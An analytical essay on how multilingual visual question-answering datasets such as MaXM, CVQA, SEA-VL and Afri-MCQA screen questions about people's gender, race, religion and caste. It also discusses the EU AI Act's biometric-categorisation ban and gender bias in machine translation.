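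4. Check whether the question assumes something else about a person, such as gender or age. If the image confirms the assumption, keep the question. If the assumption is wrong or unclear, reword the question or mark it RAI.

The other rules all concern people, so they imply a check for whether a question is about a person, though the sheet doesn't list one. The questions the team kept are consistent with this check.

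The sheet allows reviewers to use gender and age to refer to someone, as in "What is the woman holding?", because such a question isn't intended to predict or describe a trait of a protected group.

The phrase "a trait of a protected group" is ambiguous. Women are a protected group, so on a broad reading the rule covers any trait of any woman, including her height or hair colour. Everyone has a gender and an age, so reviewers would then delete nearly every question about what people look like. On a narrow reading, the rule covers only protected attributes themselves, such as gender or race. The team probably meant the narrow reading, since permission to write "the woman" would be of little use if reviewers then had to delete most questions about her.

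### The five deletions

| Question, in English | Original language | Rule it breaks | Would rewording help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the gender of a person in an elf costume? | Thai | Asks for gender | No |
| What race is the boy in the photo? | Romanian | Asks for race | No |
| What gender is the rider of the bicycle? | English | Asks for gender | No |
| Is there a woman in the photo? | French | Asks for gender, indirectly | Yes, with "person" |
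| How would you describe the red-haired girl in the picture? (Answer: "pretty") | Hebrew | Wrongly assumes a girl | Not enough |

The questions about the elf costume, the boy and the cyclist all ask directly for a protected attribute, so all three count as sensitive. The rule applies whether the cyclist has a full beard or a helmet that hides the face. It is strict, but it saves reviewers from arguing about how obvious a stranger's gender is. Appearance can also mislead, since someone in a costume may have dressed to look like somebody else.

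The Hebrew question is an odder example. Changpinyo and colleagues say it makes a wrong assumption because it uses "girl" instead of "woman", but under their own rules a reviewer could have corrected the word.

Deleting the question was right, but the wrong noun was the weakest reason to delete it. Even with the noun corrected, "How would you describe the red-haired woman?" could be answered in almost any way, so a reviewer could call it Ambiguous. The answer is also a judgement of her looks. It probably came from the person who wrote the caption, because the automatic checks let an answer like "pretty" through only if the original caption contained it.

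If the picture had shown an actual girl, the assumption would be correct. Prettiness isn't a protected attribute, so the rule about traits, read narrowly, wouldn't apply either. No rule on sensitivity would clearly cover a question that asks a model to rate a child's looks. A reviewer could stretch "sexual stereotypes", one of the listed attributes, to fit, but the sheet has no example to suggest it. The same gap affects "What are her measurements?", from the 2022 audit of English datasets. MaXM's reviewers would probably have deleted both questions as Ambiguous or Incorrect, so a count of the RAI labels would miss them. A builder who reuses these rules should add one against rating people's bodies or attractiveness.

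### "Is there a woman?" and "What is the woman holding?"

The reviewers deleted "Is there a woman in the photo?", but the rules let them keep "What is the woman holding?" if the picture shows a woman. Both questions depend on someone deciding that a person looks like a woman.

Unlike the other question, the French question requires a model to judge gender. If the photograph shows only a woman with an umbrella, a model that classifies her as a man will wrongly answer "no" to the French question, but it can still answer "umbrella" to the other. This is a fair reason to treat the French question as one that asks for an attribute.

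This reasoning fails for some pictures. If a man with a newspaper is standing next to the woman, a model can answer "What is the woman holding?" only by working out which of the two is the woman. If the photograph shows an empty street, a model can answer "no" to the French question without judging anyone's gender, but the reviewer would still have to delete the question because the rule applies whatever the image shows. By contrast, the sheet explicitly allows questions about whether an object is present, even when it is absent, so "Is there a dog in the photo?" could stay.

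Gendered answers cause a bigger problem. Reviewers may refer to people by gender, so "Who is holding the umbrella?" can stay in the dataset with the answer "a woman". A model then has to state the gender to get the question right. Under exact matching, "a person" earns nothing unless an annotator has added it to the accepted answers, and the instructions discourage answers that vague. For example, annotators can answer "What is this?" with "soda" but not "an item". The umbrella question, which the rules allow, therefore rewards a guess about gender at least as much as the one the reviewers deleted. This could matter most in the Hindi part of MaXM, which has the most "who" questions, though some of the answers may name an occupation instead of a gender.

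The sheet's test is the question's intent, which is hard to judge when software wrote the question. A more workable test would be whether the right answer would change if the person had a different gender. If it would, the reviewer can check whether the gendered word is needed to show which person is meant. "Is there a woman in the photo?" doesn't need the word and could become "Is there a person in the photo?" For "Who is holding the umbrella?", the annotators could add "a person" to the accepted answers. "What is the woman holding?" could stay as it is when a man is standing beside her.

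### "African" and "a black person"

The rule on racial terms depends on the exact word used. If a question mentions "an African man", the reviewer has to remove "African" or flag the question. "A black person" can stay, so "a black man" presumably can too. Changpinyo and colleagues don't explain the distinction. The most likely reason is that "African" describes where someone or their family comes from, which a photograph rarely shows, while skin colour is visible. A black man in a photograph could be Brazilian or British, for example.

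"Dark-skinned" fits this explanation well, but "Black" fits it less well because it also names a racial group whose members vary widely in skin colour. The distinction doesn't come from anti-discrimination law either. The California Chamber of Commerce lists "race and color" together among the classes that California protects, and Britain's Equality Act counts colour as part of race.

The rule also treats groups unevenly. A caption writer's "black man" can stay as a description of appearance, but "Asian man" has no accepted equivalent and has to become "man". The question usually still makes sense without the adjective. If the picture shows two men, though, a reviewer would have to tell them apart another way, such as by their clothes, which would often be a better way to identify a black man too.

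A rule that names specific words is easy to follow, because reviewers don't have to settle what race is before deciding about "an African kid". But the sheet gives so few examples that a reviewer who meets "a white man", "a Latina woman" or "a Japanese tourist" has to work out the principle. "White" seems to belong with "black", while "Latina" seems closer to "Asian". "Japanese" is a nationality, which is on the list of protected attributes, so the reviewer would need something in the picture besides a face to confirm it.

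The rule concerns only words for people. It gives reviewers no reason to touch a question about an African elephant or an Asian restaurant.

### Why the cross and the Arabic signs stayed

MaXM contains the French question "Is there a cross on the wall?" and the Hebrew question "Is there a building with signs in Arabic?", both with the accepted answer "yes". Religion and ancestry are both on the list, but neither question is about a person. A cross on the wall doesn't show that anyone in the building is Christian, and Arabic signs don't show who lives there. Changpinyo and colleagues present both questions as examples of the dataset's variety, since a model has to recognise a partly hidden cross in one and the Arabic language in the other.

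A deleted Hindi question also suggests that reviewers didn't treat religion as sensitive in itself. It asked what type of Buddha temple a picture showed, and they removed it as Ambiguous, not RAI-sensitive.

The distinction between objects and people is easy to apply to a wall but harder to apply to clothing. "Is the man wearing a cross?" is about an object, but a reviewer would have to flag "Is the man a Christian?" even if he were wearing the cross, because the question is about his religion. "Is the woman wearing a hijab?" is harder to classify because the word describes a garment and also suggests the wearer's religion. The reviewers' instructions don't cover this case.

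Anti-discrimination rules can count religious dress as part of religion in order to protect the wearer, but that doesn't settle whether a dataset should treat questions about it as sensitive. Cal Poly, a public university in California, includes head coverings, jewellery and other religious clothing in its definition of religion as a protected status. That makes sense for an employer, who might otherwise claim to object only to the scarf. If a dataset builder applied the same definition, questions about clothes would become sensitive whenever the clothes had a religious meaning. It seems better to keep the question about the garment and delete the one about the belief. A reviewer who sees only a scarf over someone's hair should write "headscarf", since the picture may not show why she wears it.

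### A list from American employment law

The list of protected attributes reads like an American employer's equal-opportunity policy. It ends with a catch-all for any other basis prohibited under "federal, state, or local law". Several of its phrases are close to California's in particular:

| On MaXM's list | Where similar wording appears |
|---|---|
| Religious creed | The state's Fair Employment and Housing Act |
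| Sex, including pregnancy, childbirth and breastfeeding | CalChamber's list of protected classes |
| Sexual stereotypes | CalChamber's list of protected classes |
| Genetic information or characteristics | CalChamber's list of protected classes |
| Status as a victim of domestic violence, sexual assault or stalking | Cal Poly's policy, citing the state's labour law |

Changpinyo and colleagues don't give a source for their list of what counts as sensitive. The phrase "religious creed" also appears in the summary of the Act that accompanies California's *Assembly Bill No. 1938* (2018). Google is headquartered in California, so the team may have adapted a company policy.

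The list includes details that no photograph shows, such as a person's genetic information, immigration status or history as a victim of stalking. It even covers the medical conditions of family members, who may not be in the picture. These items do little harm, but they have little effect on which questions are removed, because MaXM's general rules already exclude questions that nobody can answer from the image. A reviewer would delete "Is this man a citizen?" with or without the list. The list only affects whether the question is labelled RAI or Incorrect.

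Other items on the list do appear in photographs, but reviewers get no guidance on them. The sheet allows questions to refer to people by gender and age but not by race, and it doesn't say whether they can use disability, pregnancy or marital status. "What is the man in the wheelchair holding?" should be acceptable, because the wheelchair is visible and the question doesn't assume why he uses it. "What is the disabled man holding?" does assume a reason, and he may only have a broken leg. "What is the bride holding?" infers from a dress that the woman is married or about to be, but most reviewers would sensibly keep it. Three or four examples like these would have been more useful on the sheet than the mention of genetic information.

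Changpinyo and colleagues didn't follow employment law closely either. They treat calling a woman a "girl" as a wrong assumption about a protected attribute, whether or not she has reached 40, the age at which American age-discrimination law begins to apply. A list of sensitive subjects for photographs doesn't need to start from one written for employers.

### What the list misses outside the United States

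Caste is the most obvious gap for a dataset that includes Hindi. India's constitution forbids caste discrimination, but CalChamber's list has no separate heading for caste, and the nearest term in MaXM's list is "ancestry". Someone who asks "What is the Brahmin man holding?" is assuming that the man belongs to a particular caste. A Hindi-speaking reviewer would probably recognise the problem and could justify flagging the question under "ancestry". The catch-all clause is less helpful because it refers to "federal, state, or local law", which is American legal wording, and a reviewer in Delhi can't be expected to know what it covers.

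Other places protect different attributes. The Queensland Human Rights Commission in Australia lists parental status and political belief or activity, neither of which is in CalChamber's list. Adding parental status to the list would affect many ordinary questions. A caption writer who sees a woman with a small child may naturally write "mother", and the software can turn the caption into "What is the mother holding?" The woman might be the child's aunt or nanny, so a reviewer would then have to treat the question as making an unclear assumption and change "mother" to "woman".

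Political belief creates the opposite difficulty. The banners in a photograph of a demonstration may show which party the marchers support, so a rule that deleted every question about political belief would remove a question that the picture answers. A better question would be what is written on the banner, like MaXM's questions about the signs in Arabic.

Adding every attribute that any country protects would make the list even longer, and most of it would be irrelevant to any one reviewer. A builder could instead keep a short common list of things that captions mention, such as race, gender, age, religion, disability and family relationships. Before the native speakers for each language start reviewing, the builder could ask them what is missing, and the Hindi speakers would presumably add caste.

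### The European Union's line

The EU's AI Act restricts some of the same inferences, but in AI systems and not in datasets. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits biometric categorisation systems that sort individual people by their biometric data in order to infer any of these traits:

- race
- religion or philosophical convictions
- political views
- membership of a trade union
- sexual orientation or sex life

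The article applies to selling such a system, putting it into service or using it. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the wording of this prohibition unchanged. The new prohibitions in Article 5 concern sexual images made with AI.

Gender and age are not on the list. The European Commission's *Recital 16* gives sex, age and hair colour as examples of biometric categories, but inferring gender or age isn't banned. They also fall outside the Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells's account of the Commission's guidelines on those duties. Of the five questions that MaXM's reviewers deleted, only the one about the boy's race is about a trait on the EU's list.

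Even that question would not usually bring a model under the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists five conditions that must all hold. Someone must sell, deploy or use the system, and the system must be a biometric categorisation system, categorise individuals, do so from their biometric data, and infer one of the listed traits. The system's purpose matters a great deal. A general model that answers questions about any picture was not built to sort people by race, but a company that used the same model to sort customers' faces by race would be much more likely to break the law. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* gives, as a typical case, a social media platform that categorises people by their assumed sexual orientation.

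The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe two limits to the ban that are close to MaXM's rules. The ban covers systems that claim to deduce race from a voice, but not systems that sort people by skin colour. Sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses, doesn't count as biometric categorisation.

| Subject | MaXM's rules | EU ban on biometric inference |
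|---|---|---|
| Someone's race | Delete the question or remove the word | Covered |
| Someone's gender or age | Delete a question that asks for it; keep a correct reference | Not covered |
| Skin colour | "Dark-skinned" and "black" may describe a person | Not covered |
| Religion, judged from a face or tattoo | Delete the question | Covered |
| A scarf or cross that someone wears | No specific rule | Not covered |

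The ban could also cover counting people by ethnicity. The Commission's examples of individual categorisation include systems that estimate age, gender and ethnicity to produce demographic counts. The Future of Privacy Forum appears to treat these systems as group-level uses outside the ban, but the Commission's text is fairly clear that they categorise individuals. A system built to answer "How many Asian people are in this crowd?" from their faces could therefore be prohibited, while one that counted women would not be.

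### The exception for labelling datasets

The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images. The Commission reasons that developers may need to know which groups are in their data to avoid training a biased model. In one of its examples, a recruitment algorithm invites fewer people from an ethnic group to interviews because that group did worse in the training data. Labels for ethnicity can help a developer find and correct this. The Commission adds that the Act may require such labelling for high-risk systems.

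MaXM's reviewers remove race from questions because models shouldn't get credit for guessing it. A researcher auditing a dataset for bias has a different purpose and may need race labels, as Girrbach and colleagues did for their 400 million web images. A dataset builder can consistently do both by keeping perceived race in separate audit labels and deleting "What race is the boy?" from the questions that models have to answer.

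The exception lifts only this particular ban. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, still applies and puts extra restrictions on sensitive personal data such as race and religion. The 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which lets developers process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. According to Osborne Clarke's copy, the developer must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, must not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

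A company could meet those conditions in an internal audit, but a public benchmark could hardly meet them, because publishing it means sharing the data. If a race label attached to an identifiable person's photograph counts as sensitive data, the benchmark's builder would need another legal basis under the GDPR to release it. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the relationship between the two laws still needs clarifying.

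### What AI companies rule out

OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* passes the ban on to the company's customers. They may not categorise people by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions or the other traits in Article 5(1)(g). Gender and age are again missing from the list. The page covers what customers do with OpenAI's models, not how a model should reply when someone uploads a holiday photograph and asks about the cyclist's gender. A customer could follow these rules and still run a service that answers that question.

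In 2020, Google went further than the EU on gender by dropping the labels "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service. Two years later, Google's reviewers for MaXM could still accept "a woman" as the right answer to "Who is holding the umbrella?"

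## Assumptions added by translation and grammatical gender

MaXM's reviewers applied one set of English instructions to questions in seven languages. Speakers of some of those languages have to indicate a person's gender to form a correct sentence. A question that contains no assumptions about a person in English can therefore unintentionally imply in French that the person is a man.

### One question in four languages

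Take "What is the cyclist wearing?" In English, it suits any photograph of a person on a bicycle.

| Language | Usual translation | Where it marks the cyclist's gender | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | What is the cyclist wearing? | Nowhere | Not needed |
| French | *Que porte le cycliste ?* (man) or *Que porte la cycliste ?* (woman) | Article | *Que porte la personne à vélo ?* |
| Hebrew | *Ma lovesh rokhev ha-ofanayim?* (man) or *Ma loveshet rokhevet ha-ofanayim?* (woman) | Verb and noun | *Ma loveshet ha-dmut she-al ha-ofanayim?* |
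| Thai | *Khon khi chakkrayan sai arai?* | Nowhere | Not needed |

The French noun *cycliste* has the same form for men and women, but the article has to be *le* or *la*. Other nouns change form. *FairTranslate* (2025), which describes an English–French dataset, gives the example of "nurse", translated as *infirmier* for a man and *infirmière* for a woman. Adjectives, some verb forms and pronouns then have to agree. In Hebrew, the noun and the present-tense verb both change with gender.

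The neutral wordings use nouns whose grammatical gender doesn't depend on the person's gender. *Personne* is feminine even when the person is a man, so "la personne à vélo" (the person on the bicycle) doesn't indicate the rider's gender. The Hebrew *dmut* ("figure") works the same way but sounds a little stiff. *Adam* ("person") is more natural, but it takes masculine forms and some readers will picture a man.

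*ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) uses a classification from a European Parliament report that groups languages by how they express gender. Genderless languages, such as Finnish, have no grammatical gender in their nouns or pronouns, although they have words for "boy" and "girl". Natural gender languages, such as English, show gender mainly in pronouns. In grammatical gender languages, such as French, nouns have a gender and other words agree with them. Hebrew is also a grammatical gender language, and Thai is genderless.

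MaXM can also lose information about gender because it generates questions from English translations of captions, then translates the questions back into the original language. Suppose a Hebrew speaker captions a photograph of a *rokhevet*, a female cyclist. The software will probably translate the word as just "cyclist". When it translates the resulting question back into Hebrew, it has to choose a gender without the information in the original caption.

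### A Thai particle and a Romanian adjective

One Thai question in MaXM asked what leaves were in a photo. The software's translation ended in *khá*, a polite particle that, as Changpinyo and colleagues explain, marks the speaker as female (a man would say *khráp*). The reviewers' instructions list "not neutral" as a fault in wording, so the question counted as Almost Correct and only needed rewriting.

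The particle assigned a gender to whoever was asking the question. It didn't misdescribe anyone in the picture, because the question was about leaves. The fault is small and easy to fix, since the Thai question is grammatical without the particle.

The Romanian case is about objects. "White" is *alb* with a masculine noun and *albă* with a feminine one, so a white house is *o casă albă*. The software translated the answer "white" without a noun and often produced *alb*, which MaXM's automatic check then failed to find in the caption. According to Changpinyo and colleagues, the check removed 68% of the questions with *alb* for this reason.

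By the paper's own counts, the check removed about 65% of all the Romanian pairs that reached it, so it removed questions with *alb* only slightly more often than average.

A builder should count the Romanian mistakes separately from assumptions about people. Calling a house *alb* is a grammatical error that harms nobody. Rescigno and colleagues argue that gender bias can be measured only on words for people and other animate beings, because an object's grammatical gender is purely a matter of form. The survey *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury, 2023) makes a similar distinction using *agua*, the Spanish word for water, which is grammatically feminine but has no female meaning. If a builder reported every wrong gender ending as a sensitive question, most of the questions counted for Romanian would be about objects such as houses and cars.

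But the same automatic check can introduce gender bias when the answer is a person. Suppose a French caption mentions *une caissière*, a female cashier. The English version is "a cashier", the software translates the answer back as *un caissier*, and the check drops the pair because the masculine word isn't in the caption. A caption about a male cashier would pass. If the software defaults to masculine forms, the check will remove more questions about women than about men. Changpinyo and colleagues don't break down the losses by gender, so their paper doesn't show whether this happened.

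### How often software chooses the masculine

In 2023, Costa-jussà and colleagues measured this preference by using their dataset *Multilingual HolisticBias* to compare the quality of translations when only the gender in the source text differed. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) used the same approach in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*. They translated masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish sentences into Basque and found that the difference in quality was small and not statistically significant for most systems.

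The results were much worse in the other direction, where the software had to choose a gender. Basque has no grammatical gender, even in its pronouns. Murillo and colleagues had up to 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, translate 1,827 Basque sentences that mention people's occupations into Spanish and French. All the systems favoured masculine forms.

The team also compared the translations with employment figures for the Basque Country, where 96.5% of housekeepers are women. A score of 0 means that the share of masculine translations equals the share of men in the job, and a score of 1 means that it is twice as large. Housekeepers scored 23.4 in Spanish, which, taken literally, means that about 85% of the translations were masculine. The scores are evidently approximate, because the same calculation gives 104% for cashiers. "Nurse" was the only occupation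 that several systems consistently translated with mostly feminine forms.

Translation from English into Italian shows the same pattern. Rescigno and colleagues marked every person in a set of English sentences as male, female or ambiguous, then recorded how the ambiguous ones were translated into Italian. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in test sentences about occupations, so that nothing in the English revealed the person's gender. The table shows how often the models chose the masculine when they marked a gender.

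| Model | Study | Masculine share |
|---|---|---|
| mBART | Rescigno and colleagues | 88% |
| TowerInstruct | Rescigno and colleagues | 86% |
| TowerBase | Manna and colleagues | 86% |
| Llama 2 | Manna and colleagues | 85% |
| TowerInstruct | Manna and colleagues | 75% |

TowerInstruct is TowerBase with extra training in following translation instructions. That training seems to have helped, although the model still used the masculine three times out of four.

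A gendered pronoun in the English does not reliably lead to the right gender in the translation. Manna and colleagues also used pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she". TowerInstruct got the occupation's gender right in both sentences for 37% of pairs, and Llama 2 for 13%. A model could therefore still use the masculine form of "cyclist" when translating a question such as "What is the cyclist holding in her hand?"

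A later study by much the same team, *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. The researchers switched off a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Feminine translations became much worse, while masculine ones hardly changed. This is consistent with a model that defaults to masculine forms and needs a clear signal to use others.

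The size of the problem varies by system. In *HALF* (2025), an evaluation covering seven languages, gender bias scores in French ranged from 0.153 for OpenAI's o4-mini to 0.472 for the worst model. Newer commercial models may do better than those in these tests, but a builder would be unwise to assume so without checking a few hundred translations.

### Whether a picture helps

These translation tests all used text alone. A VQA builder also has the photograph, which often shows details missing from the English text, and a newer model could use the photograph when translating.

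There is less evidence about images. *Vision-Grounded Machine Interpreting* (2025) tested whether images or captions help a system that translates speech. They helped a good deal with words that have several meanings, but the gains were smaller for gender, where the system didn't consistently beat the speech-only version. *VIDA* (Pan, Wang and Biemann, 2026) tested translation from English into Chinese, mostly of image captions, using sentences whose meaning is clear only from the picture. Qwen3.5-27B, a recent vision model, fully resolved 46% of the test items. The test may include few ambiguities about gender, so this result shows only that models often fail to use the picture.

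*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) checked 1,540 machine-translated questions and answers from VizWiz, a VQA dataset. About one in six had a noticeable error, most often a mangled brand name. Neither this paper nor Changpinyo and colleagues counted genders added in translation. The rate of added genders could differ between VQA questions and sentences about occupations, since many VQA questions don't mention a person.

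A model that used the picture perfectly would still solve only part of the problem. It would write *la cycliste* for a rider who is plainly a woman, but it would have to guess for a rider in a full helmet and a loose jacket. The French question would then assume a gender that the picture doesn't show, so *la personne à vélo* is the better translation in that case.

### Passing in one language and failing in another

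The easiest way to filter a multilingual dataset is to review the English questions once and then translate the ones that pass. An English-speaking reviewer would rightly pass "What is the cyclist wearing?" for the rider in the helmet. If the software then translates it as "Que porte le cycliste ?", the masculine article "le" adds an assumption about the cyclist's gender that no reviewer sees. MaXM's reviewers worked after translation, so they had a chance to catch such assumptions.

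When the language versions of a dataset are supposed to match, reviewing each one separately can make them differ. The question about the helmeted cyclist passes in English and Thai, but in French or Hebrew a reviewer following MaXM's rules has to reword or flag it. If reviewers flag it, the picture and question remain only in the English and Thai versions.

This can distort comparisons between languages. For example, a benchmark might have 300 questions in each language, including 30 about people whose gender the photo doesn't show. Suppose a model gets 80% of the other 270 right in both languages, but only half of these 30. Its English score is 77%. If the French reviewers delete all 30, its French score is 80%, although the model is no better at French.

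MaXM can't show how often this happens because each language has its own questions, but losses were uneven in *EuroGEST* (2025), a dataset for testing gender stereotypes in language models. *EuroGEST* translated 3,565 English sentences into 29 languages and used software to find pairs that differed only in gender. Slavic languages lost the most sentences, probably because they often mark gender on more than one word and the filter was too strict to allow this.

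Reviewers may also disagree about whether *le cycliste* assumes the cyclist is a man. Murillo and colleagues note that masculine forms are the default in Spanish and French, so a French reviewer could read the phrase as referring to a cyclist of any gender. Rescigno and colleagues always count masculine forms as masculine rather than neutral. Their approach suits VQA better because the question is about a particular person in a photograph, not cyclists in general.

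Models also seem to treat the default masculine as referring to men. *Beyond Content* (2025) tested text-to-image models and found that masculine grammatical forms raised the share of men in the pictures by 51% on average compared with English prompts. Changpinyo and colleagues' instructions don't mention the default masculine, so MaXM's French, Hebrew, Hindi and Romanian reviewers had to decide for themselves how to interpret it.

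Rewording the French question is better than deleting it, but the French and English versions then differ slightly, and small differences in wording can affect scores. In *Translation Deserves Better* (2024), two Korean speakers examined 200 questions that a model had answered correctly in the original English but got wrong after machine translation from Korean. More than 60% of the translations had no serious error.

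A builder can avoid many of these added assumptions by rewording the English before translation. "What is the person on the bicycle wearing?" is a little clumsier than the original, but it leads to "la personne à vélo" in French, and the question is then the same in every language. If one of the languages has no workable neutral wording, the builder can leave the question out of the comparison between languages and keep it in those where a neutral wording works.

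Automatic quality checks may filter out the neutral wording. Dataset builders often use software to score translations and discard those with low scores, as EuroGEST's did. *FairQE* (2026) reports that such software tends to score masculine translations above feminine ones even when the source doesn't indicate gender, and doesn't favour neutral translations enough. These checks might therefore keep *le cycliste* and discard the neutral version.

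### "Girl", "brother" and "black"

Vocabulary, like grammar, can add assumptions. Ramesh and colleagues point out that words for relatives often have no exact equivalent, particularly in Southeast Asian languages, so translation software approximates or omits them. In Thai, an older brother is *phi chai* and a younger one is *nong chai*. Translating "What is the boy's brother holding?" into Thai therefore requires an assumption about which boy is older, which a photograph of two boys of similar height won't show.

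In English, "girl" can mean a child of five or, informally, a woman of 25. Hebrew speakers would normally call the child *yalda* and the young woman *bakhura*, so a translator has to narrow down the age. This may be how MaXM's Hebrew question came to call a woman a girl, since its caption was translated into English and back, though Changpinyo and colleagues don't say. The French *fille* also means "daughter", so if a man is standing next to the girl, "Que tient la fille ?" (What is the girl holding?) could suggest that he is her father.

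MaXM's instructions give the permitted phrase "a black person" only in English. The ordinary Hindi word for the colour, *kala*, is a comment on complexion when applied to a person, and it can be an insult. A Hindi reviewer who translated the phrase word for word could approve a question that many Hindi speakers would find offensive.

Ramesh and colleagues expect mismatches between languages, like those in words for relatives, to affect race, religion and caste too. They argue that translating English bias tests into other languages isn't enough. Translating a list of permitted words wouldn't be enough either. Native speakers would have to draw up the Hindi list, and it might well leave out the literal translation of "black".

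## Guidance for people who write questions about their own culture

For MaXM, native speakers corrected questions that software had written. In other projects, native speakers read instructions on what to avoid and then write the questions themselves. This removes one source of error, since a French speaker looking at the photograph can choose between *le cycliste* and *la cycliste* without going through English. But the questions then depend heavily on how each writer interprets the instructions.

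Few projects publish the instructions they give question writers. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), which reviews earlier datasets for testing language models on cultural knowledge, found guidelines for annotators in only one of them. Among VQA datasets, *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) is an exception, as it was published with its full guidelines. It has 10,374 multiple-choice questions about 5,239 images, in 31 languages and from 30 countries, and every question comes in both the local language and English.

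### Who wrote CVQA's questions

Romero and colleagues recruited 76 contributors through linguistic groups and language-technology communities. Contributors had to be fluent in the language and familiar with the local culture. Of the 36 who answered a questionnaire, about 89% had lived in the country for more than 16 years. About a third were women, and many were between 18 and 30. Anyone who supplied at least 100 validated questions became a co-author.

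The instruction about sensitive questions is a single sentence: "Be mindful of cultural sensitivities and avoid stereotyping or misrepresenting cultural aspects." The team also asked contributors to avoid sensitive images that would perpetuate stereotypes. Neither instruction mentions gender, ethnicity or religion. The guidelines' examples of bad questions illustrate other faults. For instance, "Where is this monument located?" is ambiguous because the answer could be a city or a country.

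A second contributor from the same country and language then checked each question, and could edit it, comment on it or approve it with a star. Romero and colleagues encouraged these validators to look for common mistakes such as typos, questions with no cultural content and questions that need no image. Their list did not include stereotypes. There were 76 contributors for 39 combinations of country and language, so the validator may often have been the only contributor other than the writer for that combination.

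### Asking which religion people practise

One model example in CVQA's guidelines shows an altar in Malaysia. The first question asks which deity people worship there, and the answer is Datuk Gong, a local guardian spirit. The second asks what religion the altar's users practise. The right answer is Taoism, and the other options are Buddhism, Islam and Hinduism.

Under MaXM's rules, the first question could stay because it is about the altar, much like the question about a cross on a wall. The second asks about people's religion, which is on MaXM's list of protected attributes, so a reviewer would probably have to flag it. That would be a little harsh, because the altar is evidence about the people who use it, and the question doesn't ask anyone to guess a stranger's religion from a face.

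A better objection is that the answer may be wrong for some of those people. Someone who leaves an offering to Datuk Gong may well identify as a Buddhist, but the question treats "Buddhism" as a wrong answer. Asking "Which religious tradition is this altar associated with?" would test much the same knowledge without assigning a religion to the people who use the altar.

The question is in Malay, but Romero and colleagues selected contributors by language and familiarity with the local culture, not by religion or ethnic group. The writer may have used such altars since childhood or only walked past them. In a country with several large religious communities, being a native speaker is weak evidence that someone knows a particular community's practices from the inside.

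Other model examples also involve protected attributes. In an Indonesian example, the question is what some people are doing, and the answer is performing ablution, the washing before Muslim prayer. In a Nigerian one, the question is which ceremony is taking place, and the answer is a traditional marriage. Religion and marital status are on MaXM's list, but these answers name an activity in the picture. Deleting these questions would remove the kind of knowledge CVQA is meant to test.

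CVQA's contributors included religion deliberately. One of the dataset's ten categories, on people and everyday life, explicitly covers "routine religious activities". A newer Polish dataset, *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), has a category for religion and tradition that includes rituals and beliefs. Both datasets treat religion as part of a culture, whereas MaXM's rules treat it as a fact about a person. The two views conflict mainly when a question is about the person rather than the practice, as the second altar question is.

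### School fights and religious dress in SEA-VL

*Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025) describes SEA-VL, a collection of images from Southeast Asia. Contributors submitted about 10,000 of their own photographs over 85 days, and the team accepted 8,018 of them after an average of 2.6 validators had looked at each one.

Validators first had to say whether the photo was "OK and appropriate". They had to answer no if it was blurry, badly cropped or apparently AI-generated, or if it contained "harmful stereotypes". The guideline's example is *tawuran*, a gang fight between Indonesian high-school students. Such fights do happen, so the objection is to what the picture suggests about Indonesians.

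A concrete example is more useful than CVQA's general sentence, especially because SEA-VL's validators didn't have to come from the country in the photo. Under the guideline, they had to look up anything unfamiliar on Google or Wikipedia. But a single example about violence doesn't help much with a picture that stereotypes women or an ethnic minority.

The scoring could also override a valid objection. A photo passed the quality question if its average score was above 0.5, and a third validator joined if the first two disagreed. Suppose a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. If one validator recognises *tawuran* and says no, but the other two see only a sharp photo and say yes, the photo passes with an average of 0.67.

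Cahyawijaya and colleagues also told validators to flag sensitive or explicit images, such as those with blood or revealing costumes, and to add a comment. They report that this "was not a serious issue" because most submissions showed food, landmarks, objects and everyday life. They don't say how many images were flagged, and the roughly 2,000 photos they didn't accept could have failed for any reason, including poor focus, a bad caption or too few reviews.

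A later project used SEA-VL's crowdsourced photos for about 1,100 questions in nine languages. According to *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, one native speaker wrote each question and two others reviewed it. The instructions were to ask about culturally important things, including "traditional attire" and "religious practices", and to avoid generic questions such as "What color is the shirt?" Writers therefore had to skip some of the safest questions about people and choose subjects that need more care.

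The same instructions rule out "What is her name?" unless the picture shows the name, but not because a name is private. They don't cover when writers may assume that someone is a "her", or how to refer to ethnicity. Asking which religion a woman in a headscarf practises would seem to fit the recommended subjects. A reviewer could still reject the question, but only by arguing that a headscarf doesn't establish her religion.

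### More review in Afri-MCQA

Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) followed CVQA's guidelines for *Afri-MCQA*, a dataset of about 7,500 questions in 15 African languages, and kept the guidelines' sentence on cultural sensitivities word for word. They hired native speakers through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and reviewed the writers' work much more closely than CVQA's had been. Each writer first submitted 50 trial questions. An experienced native speaker, called a language coordinator, then reviewed all the remaining submissions in that language and discussed any problems with the writer. The project team settled disagreements and did a final check.

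The coordinators' written checklist has a section on cultural sensitivity, with instructions to avoid "reinforcing negative cultural stereotypes", ensure a dignified portrayal and include "both traditional and modern aspects". A coordinator can judge the last point only across a whole set of questions, since a single photo often shows only one of the two. The section doesn't mention gender, ethnicity or religion.

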